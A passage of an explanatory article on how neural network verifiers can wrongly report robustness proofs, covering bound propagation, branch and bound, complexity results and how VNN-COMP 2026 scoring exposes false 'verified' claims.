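# Testing the soundness of neural network verifiers when no other verifier can refute a claim

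## What does a neural network verifier claim, and when is the claim false?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property on every input in a given region. Engineers want such proofs for networks that advise pilots or steer vehicles, because even a large number of tests leaves some inputs untried. But verifiers are large programs, and a bug can make one report a proof when some input in the region violates the property.

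### Networks, regions and properties

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training has fixed the weights and constants, the network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses a property of such a function as an implication: if the input x belongs to a set X, called the input region, then the output f(x) belongs to a set Y.

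The standard case is the robustness of a classifier to small changes in its input. Suppose that the network assigns an image x₀ to its correct class y. The region then contains every image in which no single number differs from its counterpart in x₀ by more than a small amount ε. The network gives each class a score, and the margin h(x) is the score of class y minus the highest score among the other classes. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the property to prove as:

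for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, h(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) ) > 0

As long as the margin stays above zero, class y wins and the classification does not change.

Checking every input is infeasible even for tiny regions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of test problems with small colour images of 3,072 numbers each and ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Even if each number can only stay the same or move one whole step up or down, one such region can hold 3 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits.

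Properties can also concern networks that don't process images. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that recommend manoeuvres to an aircraft from the relative position and heading of an intruder. In this example, the region covers situations where the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and the property requires that the network never rate a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option.

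### The verdicts

Verifiers try to determine whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input in the region that violates the property. Researchers in logic call a set of constraints "sat" (satisfiable) if something fulfils it and "unsat" if nothing does. As Brix and colleagues explain, the constraints here describe a counterexample, so "unsat" means that no counterexample exists and the verifier has verified the property. "Sat" means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. The verifier has then falsified the property, and it normally provides the counterexample as well. If the verifier returns "unknown" or times out, the question stays open. This is common because every test problem, or instance, has a time limit along with its network and property.

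A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" on an instance that has a counterexample. Returning "verified" on such an instance is a false verification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it returns "verified" whenever the property holds. Neither property implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "verified" whenever it finds none is complete, because it will find none when the property holds. Such a program is unsound because its search can miss a counterexample that exists. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also requires a sound algorithm to produce only genuine counterexamples, and a complete one to settle every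 instance in finite time.

### How a verifier reaches its verdict

Most verifiers go from cheap methods to expensive ones: first an attack, then bound propagation, then branch and bound. A network small enough to check by hand shows all three at work. It has one input, two hidden ReLUs and one output, which serves directly as the margin:

h(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − 1.5 ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

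The property that h(x) > 0 on the whole region is false. For x > 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and h(x) = 1.2 − x, which never drops below 0.2 in the region. For x < 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and h(x) = 1.2 + 1.5x, which falls to 0 at x = −0.8 and to −0.3 at x = −1. The counterexamples fill the leftmost tenth of the region.

An attack searches for counterexamples by repeatedly computing the slope of h at its current point and taking a step that lowers h, without leaving the region. Starting from x = −0.4, it reaches a counterexample at x = −1, which settles the instance. Starting from x = 0.4, it moves right because h decreases in that direction, and it ends at x = 1 with a margin of 0.2 and no counterexample. Attacks therefore often restart from many random points, though some verifiers do much less. The one in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) takes ten steps from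 a single random start before moving on. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no counterexample. The attack also doesn't have to come first. A configuration that the software company MathWorks documents for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, runs the attack afterwards, and a newer tool called Agate runs it in parallel with the proof search.

Bound propagation instead treats the whole region at once. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, the verifier computes for each layer a range guaranteed to contain every value the layer can take. Here the input lies in [−1, 1], so each ReLU lies in [0, 1], and h is at least 1.2 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.3 and at most 1.2. If the lower bound were above zero, the verifier could stop and report "verified". Because the range includes values on both sides of zero, it neither proves nor refutes the property.

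The lower bound is so loose because the calculation lets both ReLUs equal 1 at the same time, which is impossible for any x. Better methods, such as the CROWN family, keep track of how each value depends on the input. On this region ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and substituting these lines gives h(x) ≥ −0.05 + 0.25x. The minimum of that line is −0.3, at x = −1. The bound still fails to prove the property, but its minimum gives a point to check. Here that point is a real counterexample, though in a larger network it may be an artefact of a loose bound. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses such minimising points to decide where to refine the analysis next.

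When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verification methods were special cases of this scheme. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled pieces, which at first contains only the whole region. It takes a piece from the list and computes bounds. If the lower bound is above zero, it discards the piece, because the piece can't contain a counterexample. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the piece and adds the parts to the list. The example goes as follows with interval bounds and a first cut at zero.

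| Piece | Lower bound on h | Upper bound on h | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −1.3 | 1.2 | inconclusive, split at 0 |
| [0, 1] | 0.2 | 1.2 | discard |
| [−1, 0] | −0.3 | 1.2 | inconclusive, examine further |

On the left half, the verifier can evaluate the network at x = −1, find h = −0.3 and return "falsified" with that point. Using bounds alone, it would reach [−1, −0.875] after three more halvings, where the upper bound is −0.1125 and every point is a counterexample.

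Splitting the input range works in one dimension but is impractical in thousands. Verifiers of image classifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, treating positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases, which *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes as far more efficient. (In the example, the cut at zero splits both the input range and the ReLU.) The number of pieces can still grow very large. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* processes up to 2,000 pieces at a time on a graphics processor and still runs into its time limit, so it is incomplete in practice even though its method is complete in principle.

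Suppose the splitting routine has a bug and puts only the right half back on the list. The verifier bounds it, gets 0.2, discards it and finds the list empty. In the branch-and-bound pseudocode by Boetius and colleagues, the verifier reports that the property holds when the list is empty, so the program returns "verified" for a property that fails at x = −1. The loop never checks that the pieces it discarded add up to the region it started from.

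An error in the bounds can produce the same false result faster. To get a lower bound on h, the verifier has to subtract the largest possible value of ReLU(−x). If a sign error makes it subtract the smallest instead, it computes 1.2 − 1 − 0 = 0.2 for the whole region and reports "verified" without splitting the region.

### Sound algorithms and sound programs

In both cases the algorithm is sound but its implementation is not. *DelBugV* (2023), which presents a tool for shrinking the inputs that trigger such bugs, describes verification techniques as typically sound in theory and attributes the wrong results to implementation bugs. A published soundness proof covers the algorithm, but the user runs a program that includes a file reader, a numerical library, often a commercial solver, and a good deal of code written for speed.

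A verifier can also be unsound when it works as its designers intended. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entrant, estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled and optimised points and returns "unsat" if that range contains no violation. Its developer states, in the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, that these verdicts are unsound because the true range may be wider than the estimate.

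Errors can enter a soundly designed verifier at every stage, starting with how it reads the property. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for properties, lacked a well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the tools accepted subtly different syntax. A verifier that misreads a property may correctly prove a different one. Errors can also come from layers that the code only partly supports. Zhou and colleagues traced false verifications to how auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds, handled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The code assumed that the windows never overlap or leave gaps, and when they did, it returned wrong bounds without raising an error.

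Many verifiers use an external solver for part of the work. For instance, a verifier may use a linear-programming package to check whether any point satisfies the constraints of a branch, and discard the branch if the package finds none. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warns that a solver working in floating-point arithmetic may report that constraints are infeasible when they have a solution. The discarded branch could therefore contain a counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculations, or make the deployed network differ from the idealised one in the proof.

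*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses lost branches in VERAPAK, a verifier written in Python. Davis and colleagues examined the routine that splits regions because a dropped piece would "silently invalidate the tool's safety guarantees". They rewrote the routine in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the pieces always cover the original region without overlapping. The logic grew from about 100 lines to roughly 400. The proof applies to the Dafny model, which uses exact real numbers, and not to the Python program that people run. To connect the two, they ran the Python code on 100,000 generated regions and found no violation of the proved properties. This is good evidence about one component, but it is testing rather than proof. The separate verifiers that VERAPAK calls to judge each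 piece must also be sound.

It is hard to say how often such errors reach a neural network verifier's final verdict, because nobody knows the right answer on difficult instances. For a rough comparison, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a trial of general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. Most runs were inconclusive, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong. The great majority of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, and all ten false "safe" verdicts came from one tool, PeSCo, which answered "safe" only 34 times. These tools were not built for neural networks, so the rates do not carry over to specialised verifiers, but a tool can be wrong in almost a third of its "safe" verdicts even when the error rate across all tools is low.

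In safety-critical use, a false verification does more harm than a timeout. After a timeout, the engineers know the question is open, and they can allow more computing time, prove the property for a smaller region, retrain the network or keep a human in charge of the cases concerned. After a false verification, they have no reason to do any of this. In the aircraft example, the network would go into service even though it gives the wrong advice for an approaching intruder, with a supposed proof on file that no such case exists. VNN-COMP's scoring reflects this difference. It awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for an incorrect verdict.

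## Why is a false "verified" harder to expose than a false "violated"?

A penalty for wrong verdicts has an effect only if someone can show that a verdict is wrong. A false "violated" is easy to expose because the verifier reports a specific input. Without a second verifier, anyone can check that the input lies in the region, run the network on it and compare the output with the property. In the two-ReLU example above, a reported violation at x = −1 can be confirmed by calculating 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. At x = −0.5 the output is 0.45, so a violation reported there would be false. Rejecting a counterexample can still leave the instance open, because a different input might violate the property.

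Rounding makes this check slightly less certain. Ladner and colleagues concede that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may pass or fail depending on the numerical details of how the network runs. But such disputes concern the last decimal places of a known input, which both sides can examine.

A "verified" verdict covers infinitely many inputs, but the verifier normally returns only that one word. Running the network can refute the verdict but never confirm it. A challenger has to expose a false one by finding a counterexample that the verifier missed.

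### Short refutations and long proofs

Complexity theory makes the asymmetry precise. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it, so a fast method for it would solve them all.

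Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The short proof of a "yes" is the counterexample itself. To show that the problem is hard, they translated 3-SAT into it, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three true-or-false variables, or their negations, be true. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute a negation as 1 − x and a clause as

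1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network then adds the values of its n clauses, and the sum is n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, identified and closed two gaps in the proof. One arises because the network accepts any input between 0 and 1, including fractions. Katz and colleagues added a component meant to force each input x to within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. It requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, but every x from 0 to 1 meets that condition. If all inputs are 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause counts as true, and even a formula with no solution counts as satisfied. Sälzer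 and Lange instead require |x − 1/2| − 1/2 = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1 and can be computed with two ReLUs. They note that a follow-up paper by Katz and colleagues had already repaired this step in another way.

The other gap is that Katz and colleagues assumed a counterexample has a short description, but a real number can have endlessly many digits. Sälzer and Lange first guess which ReLUs are active. This makes the network linear, so finding a suitable input becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly and which has a solution of bounded length if it has any. NP-completeness therefore stands. It also follows that whenever a "verified" verdict on a ReLU network is false, a short refutation exists, although it is difficult to find.

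A true "verified" verdict may have no short proof. It claims that no counterexample exists, and deciding whether such a claim is true is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for several notions of robustness. If every true "verified" verdict had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, although nobody has proved it.

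The obvious proof of a "verified" result is the verifier's own case analysis, which can be enormous. A network with n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, though in practice their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Even so, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof certificates some verifiers write for a separate checker tend to be extremely large.

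Sälzer and Lange show that finding a counterexample remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is coNP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and layers at most four units wide. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examines whether hard instances depend on finely tuned weights by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to weights between −1 and 1. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way.

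These are all worst-case results. They make it unlikely that any method can supply a short proof for every true verdict, but Soltanalian's theorem doesn't imply that typical trained networks are hard. Many true verdicts have short proofs, such as the interval bound for the right half of the example region.

### How a search misses a counterexample

Most challengers begin with a gradient attack. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that the attack succeeds only if it starts in a counterexample's basin of attraction, the set of points from which descent leads to the counterexample. In the two-ReLU example, every start to the left of zero leads to x = −1, so the basin covers half of the region, although counterexamples fill only a tenth of the region. Ten random starts all miss the basin about 0.1% of the time, whereas ten random inputs without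 descent all miss the counterexamples 35% of the time.

Gradients are less reliable for finding counterexamples in larger networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a handwritten eight for which a gradient-based attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no counterexample. A complete solver then found one in the same region, an image that the network classifies as a two. The paper attributes such failures to the step size and to gradients that point the wrong way.

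*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the Reluplex verifier to find the counterexamples closest to given images. An attack could reach the closest counterexample if it first took a small step towards it, but that requires knowing where the counterexample is. Random first steps did not help significantly. For the digit nine on one network trained to resist attacks, the closest counterexamples were 21% to 47% closer to the image than those the attack found. If the radius of the region being verified falls between the two distances, the region contains a counterexample, but the attack's best result lies outside it.

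*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* found that the attack's success rate also drops sharply when the nearest counterexample lies close to the edge of the region. People who deliberately hide counterexamples can exploit this weakness. Attack software also has bugs. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), the versions of a standard attack in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point was a counterexample. A challenger using one of them could therefore miss a counterexample that the search had found.

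Counterexamples are even harder to find in high dimensions. Some of the test networks that Zhou and colleagues built take images of 25 numbers. Suppose that the counterexamples form a cube one tenth as wide as the region in each of the 25 dimensions. The cube fills 10⁻²⁵ of the region, and a tester who tries a billion random inputs per second would need about 300 million years on average to hit it. Even a cube 57.5% as wide as the region fills only a millionth of it. Gradient descent improves the odds if the basin of starting points that lead to the cube is larger than the cube itself, but a basin half as wide as the region in every dimension contains only one starting point in 34 million.

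Not every set of counterexamples shrinks like this. If a violation depends on only one of the numbers, and a tenth of that number's range causes it, then a tenth of the region consists of counterexamples, whatever the dimension. The cube represents violations that need all 25 numbers to fall within narrow ranges.

Attacks nevertheless work well on many networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran a standard attack from many starting points and found that it ended at widely scattered points, with very similar values of the error being maximised. Where that holds, one starting point is about as good as another. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly. A failed attack is therefore some evidence for a "verified"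 verdict, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the attack was to succeed if the verdict were false.

### What a failed refutation is worth

Let p be the share of "verified" claims that are false, and let q be the probability that the challengers, taken together, expose a false one. They never expose a true one, because it has no counterexample. Out of all claims, a share pq is exposed and 1 − pq survives. The false survivors make up p(1 − q), so the chance that an unrefuted claim is false is

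p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If p = 5%, 50 of 1,000 claims are false. With q = 90%, the challengers expose 45 of them, leaving 5 false claims among the remaining 955, or about 0.5%. With q = 5%, they expose 2.5 on average, leaving 47.5 false claims among the remaining 997.5, or about 4.8%, so a claim that survives is barely more likely to be true than it was before the challenge.

| Chance of exposing a false claim (q) | Unrefuted claims that are false, if p = 5% | Unrefuted claims that are false, if p = 20% |
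|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

A failed refutation multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 1 − q. The values of p and q here are illustrative. Nobody has measured either for neural network verifiers in general, and both vary with the verifier and the instance.

q is probably lowest on the instances that matter most, the ones a new verifier settles to show an advance over earlier verifiers. If an attack could easily falsify such an instance, someone would already have done so, so any remaining counterexamples are ones that existing searches miss. For one set of test problems in the 2026 competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 runs timed out. According to Ladner and colleagues, 18 of the 60 instances in the final set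 come from those timeouts. The competition's strongest tool has therefore already spent 1,000 seconds on each of those 18 without finding a counterexample that could refute a new verifier's "verified".

Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of how low q can fall. They tested seven configurations of four verifiers on instances with planted counterexamples designed to evade attacks. In 42 of the 61 combinations of configuration and network type that they could test, the verifier falsified none of the instances. These instances are harder to falsify than most, because the researchers kept only those that survived strong attacks.

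A high average q can hide this weakness. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 "verified" claims concern easy instances, where challengers expose 95% of false claims, and 100 concern hard instances, where they expose 5%. If 5% of the claims in each group are false, the challengers expose 43 of the 50 false claims on average, an overall q of 86%. Of the seven they miss, nearly five concern hard instances. An unrefuted claim has a 0.3% chance of being false on an easy instance and a 4.8% chance on a hard one.

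## How does the verification competition VNN-COMP decide who is right?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has publicly tested verifiers' claims every year since 2020. Research teams run their tools on the same instances, and a competitor can expose a false "verified" result by finding a counterexample. In 2026, the organisers ran thirteen tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost and presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. The full set had 3,618 instances, with time limits totalling 147.5 hours. α,β-CROWN came first, and Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

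### The rules in 2026

A benchmark is a group of related instances, such as 200 images for one classifier. The regular track consists of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and six more form an extended track.

On each instance, a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for "unknown", a crash or a timeout. Its score on a benchmark is its total points as a percentage of the highest total that any tool reached there, so the best tool scores 100 and a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

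This makes the effect of an error on a tool's score depend on the benchmark. On cersyve, a set of 12 instances about control systems, the verifier nnenum returned three correct verdicts and one incorrect one and finished with −120 points. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances about text classifiers, it had 54 incorrect results and still finished with 310 points. In the published totals, a benchmark score also never falls below zero, so once a tool's points on a benchmark are negative, further errors there don't lower its score. Agate, a newcomer, had −97,530 points on safeNLP, which counted as 0, as did nnenum's −120 on cersyve.

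To apply these rules, the organisers need to know which verdicts are correct, but they generally don't know the ground truth in advance, as Ladner and colleagues state. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must prove it with a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered "verified" on that instance loses 150 points. If it is invalid or missing, the tool that claimed the violation loses 150 points instead. A tool that answers "verified" doesn't have to supply evidence, and its verdict counts as correct unless a competitor refutes it.

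### From voting to counterexamples

The organisers developed this rule in stages. The first competition, in 2020, had no winner, and each team ran its tool on its own hardware. In 2021 the organisers ran the tools themselves and deducted 100 points for an incorrect result. They did not yet require counterexamples, so they had nothing to check when two tools contradicted each other.

In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) consider two ways to decide which verdict is correct. Under majority voting, the verdict that most tools return counts as correct. Under "odd-one-out", a tool counts as wrong only if it alone disagrees with all the others. If several tools share the dissenting verdict, or if only two tools finish and they disagree, the instance is not scored. Their published benchmark scores use odd-one-out, although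 Brix and colleagues later described the 2021 scheme as a majority vote.

Under either scheme, if four verifiers wrongly report "verified" and a fifth finds a real counterexample, the fifth loses 100 points. Bak and colleagues acknowledged that the tool that disagreed may have been correct. With one way of measuring startup time, the choice of scheme also decided the order of the tools OVAL and ERAN, which finished 0.9 points apart. The organisers awarded both third place.

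From 2022, a tool that claimed a violation had to prove it by submitting a counterexample file. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that this often allowed the organisers to establish the ground truth and identify the tool at fault. In particular, they found that CGDTest had often answered "unsat" on instances where other tools had counterexamples.

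CGDTest is a testing program that uses gradient descent to look for an input that meets given constraints. Its team's description mentions no method for proving that no such input exists. It had 41 incorrect results, but 304 of its "unsat" verdicts (claims that no such input exists) counted as correct, and it finished fifth of eleven with 408.4 points. PeregriNN, which its developers describe as sound and complete, had no incorrect results and came sixth with 399.0. CGDTest ranked higher partly because it entered 12 benchmarks and PeregriNN only seven.

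The new rule also penalized α,β-CROWN for a correct verdict, because its competition version had failed to save the counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that by the 2025 competition the penalty had risen to 150 points and the earlier bonus for fast verdicts had disappeared.

### When is a counterexample valid?

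The organisers can't always tell whether a counterexample is valid. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), a message to participants, describes inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results for 2025, one with no tolerance for numerical error and one with a small tolerance. The two rankings differ only in the order of fifth and sixth place, which Kaulen and colleagues identify as NNV and nnenum.

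A tolerance can also make two contradictory verdicts correct at once, because it changes the problem the tools are solving. Suppose the region for the two-ReLU network from the first section runs from −0.79995 to 1. The lowest margin in it is 1.2 − 1.5 × 0.79995 = 0.000075, so the property holds. If the organisers allow an error of 0.0001 in the input, a tool can submit x = −0.80005, where the margin is −0.000075. That point violates the property but lies just outside the region, so a tool that returns it and a tool that proves the property would both be right.

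For 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and ignore the output the tool reported. If the result violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and refutes every "verified" claim on that instance. If the result misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise other tools.

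In the example, the point x = −0.79995 falls into this middle group. It lies in the region, and its margin of 0.000075 is just short of a violation. The tool that returns it and the tool that verifies the property both earn 10 points, even though their answers contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It protects tools whose genuine counterexamples come out slightly differently in the reference run, but it also leaves a false verification unpenalized if competitors' best counterexamples all fall within the tolerance.

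| Verdict | Result of the check | Points |
|---|---|---|
| verified | no competitor has an exact counterexample | 10 |
| verified | a competitor has an exact counterexample | −150 |
| falsified | exact counterexample | 10, and it refutes "verified" verdicts |
| falsified | output misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10, but it refutes nobody |
| falsified | counterexample invalid or missing | −150 |
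| unknown, timeout or crash | none | 0 |

### What the scoring rewards

Let p be the probability that a "verified" claim is false, and let d be the probability that a competitor exposes it if it is. (This d is the q of the previous section, with the other participants as the only challengers.) The tool loses 150 points with probability pd. Otherwise it gains 10, whether or not the claim is true. Its expected score is

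10(1 − pd) − 150pd = 10 − 160pd

Answering "unknown" scores 0, so claiming "verified" has a higher expected score whenever pd, the chance that the claim is false and competitors expose it, is below 1/16, or 6.25%. If competitors expose every false claim, a tool maximizes its expected score by claiming "verified" only when its chance of being wrong is below 6.25%. If they expose 5% of false claims, even a claim that the developers know to be false has an expected score of 2 points. If they expose none, a false claim scores the same 10 points as a correct one.

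Raising the penalty helps only where d is well above zero. The increase from 100 to 150 points lowered the break-even value of pd from 9.1% to 6.25%. If competitors expose 1% of false claims, deterring a claim with a 50% chance of being false would take a penalty of 1,990 points. No penalty deters a false claim that nobody can expose. The formula also treats each claim separately, but a tool whose total on a benchmark is already far below zero can make more false claims without hurting its final score.

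On four of the regular-track benchmarks in 2026, no tool found a valid counterexample, so the competition could not have exposed a false "verified" verdict. These benchmarks cover components of computer systems, a large image classifier, an object detector and vision transformers, and they have 484 instances in total. A program that printed "verified" for every instance without opening a network file would have scored 100 on each benchmark. Its total of 400 would have put it in thirteenth place out of fourteen, behind SobolBox (450.8) and ahead of Agate (0). Many of its verdicts would probably have been true, since α,β-CROWN verified 401 of the 484 instances.

 

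Benchmark designers can raise d by including instances that have known counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team kept such instances, about 18% of the total, in its CIFAR-100 image benchmark to catch unsound verifiers. These instances catch a program that only guesses, but not one that runs an attack to find counterexamples before it guesses. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that starts with a standard gradient attack, found counterexamples on 33 of the 200 instances, as many as any other tool. If it had answered "verified" on the remaining 167, and no competitor had a counterexample for any of them, it would have earned 2,000 points, against 1,600 for α,β-CROWN, which won the benchmark.

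In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want "unsat" verdicts to require proofs. They also plan to explore using known answers as ground truth on benchmarks that have them, such as SAT ReLU, whose designer knows the correct verdict on every instance.

### The 2026 list of incorrect results

The organisers publish a count of incorrect results for each tool. The 2026 count covers the regular track and lists eight tools, five of which (Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and N2v) had no incorrect results.

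| Tool | Incorrect results | "Verified" verdicts credited |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |

These counts include invalid and missing counterexamples as well as false verifications. For example, Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission produced invalid ones. Consistent with this, Agate received no credit for any counterexample in the competition.

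The benchmark totals show which kind of verdict drew some of the penalties. A "verified" verdict draws a penalty only if someone has an exact counterexample, so a penalty on an instance without one must come from a false or badly documented claim of a violation. All three of ACT's penalties on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks came from such claims. So did at least six of Agate's 18 penalties on cGAN, a benchmark of image generators, because only 12 of cGAN's 21 instances have a known counterexample. A bug that spoils genuine counterexamples doesn't explain those six, so Agate probably had another fault too.

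Without Agate, 180 incorrect results remain, of which at most 177 can be false verifications. The other twelve tools received credit for 12,948 "verified" verdicts, so competitors exposed at most 1.3% of these tools' "verified" claims as false. This percentage estimates pd, not p, and is far below the break-even value of 6.25%.

The errors are also concentrated on benchmarks where at least one tool solved every instance. These benchmarks account for 169 of the 180 incorrect results, and safeNLP alone accounts for 140. On ten other benchmarks, no tool solved every instance. Agate was the only tool penalized on eight of those, which have 926 instances in total. The other two are cGAN, where SobolBox received two penalties, and SoundnessBench, which had nine penalties and contains counterexamples planted by its designers.

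The verifiers may have made fewer mistakes on the eight hard benchmarks. A few bugs that happened to affect safeNLP could produce much of this pattern. But the scores would look the same if there were false verifications that nobody could expose.

### SobolBox: credit without proof

The competition entrant SobolBox estimates output ranges from sampled points and openly offers no proof. In the two-ReLU example with the original region, a search that explored only positive inputs would find margins from 0.2 to 1.2 and answer "unsat", although the margin falls to −0.3 at x = −1.

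The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 "unsat" verdicts. They contributed about 224 of its 450.8 points, almost half.

| Benchmark | Inputs per network | "Unsat" verdicts credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench (lattice networks) | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| cGAN | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Collins RUL (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 400–800 | 1 | 0 |

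Other tools' results suggest that these verdicts are correct. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, which all use methods designed to produce proofs, each solved every instance of ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN, TLL Verify Bench and Collins RUL without a penalty. All three therefore confirmed 195 of SobolBox's 204 verdicts. The remaining nine verdicts, all on cGAN, were each confirmed by at least one other tool, but one of these verdicts had only a single confirmation.

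Both penalties fell on cGAN instances that have counterexamples. The published results don't show whether SobolBox answered "unsat" on them or submitted a bad counterexample. If it answered "unsat" both times, two of its 11 "unsat" verdicts on that benchmark were wrong. The penalties lowered SobolBox's points from 190 to −110, and its score for the benchmark was 0.

SobolBox's success depends on the networks having few inputs. All but one of its credited "unsat" verdicts are for networks with at most five inputs, where a few thousand well-placed points can cover a region fairly densely. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it returned no credited "unsat" verdict and found counterexamples on only 203 of the 662 instances that have them. Its record on ACAS Xu is therefore weak evidence about how its method would perform on image classifiers.

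Two other entrants, NNV and N2v, include conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives probabilistic guarantees rather than proof. The published results don't show which of their verdicts relied on it. An "unsat" verdict earns 10 points if no competitor produces a counterexample, whether it rests on a complete case analysis, a probabilistic guarantee or an estimate from sampled points.

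## What happens when one verifier claims a success that no other can refute?

Marabou in 2023 and ACT in 2026 each claimed to have verified every instance of VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark, and no competitor could produce a counterexample to either claim. Marabou later turned out to be unsound on these networks. ACT's 200 "verified" verdicts earned full credit. The way the benchmark's instances were chosen makes such claims very hard to judge.

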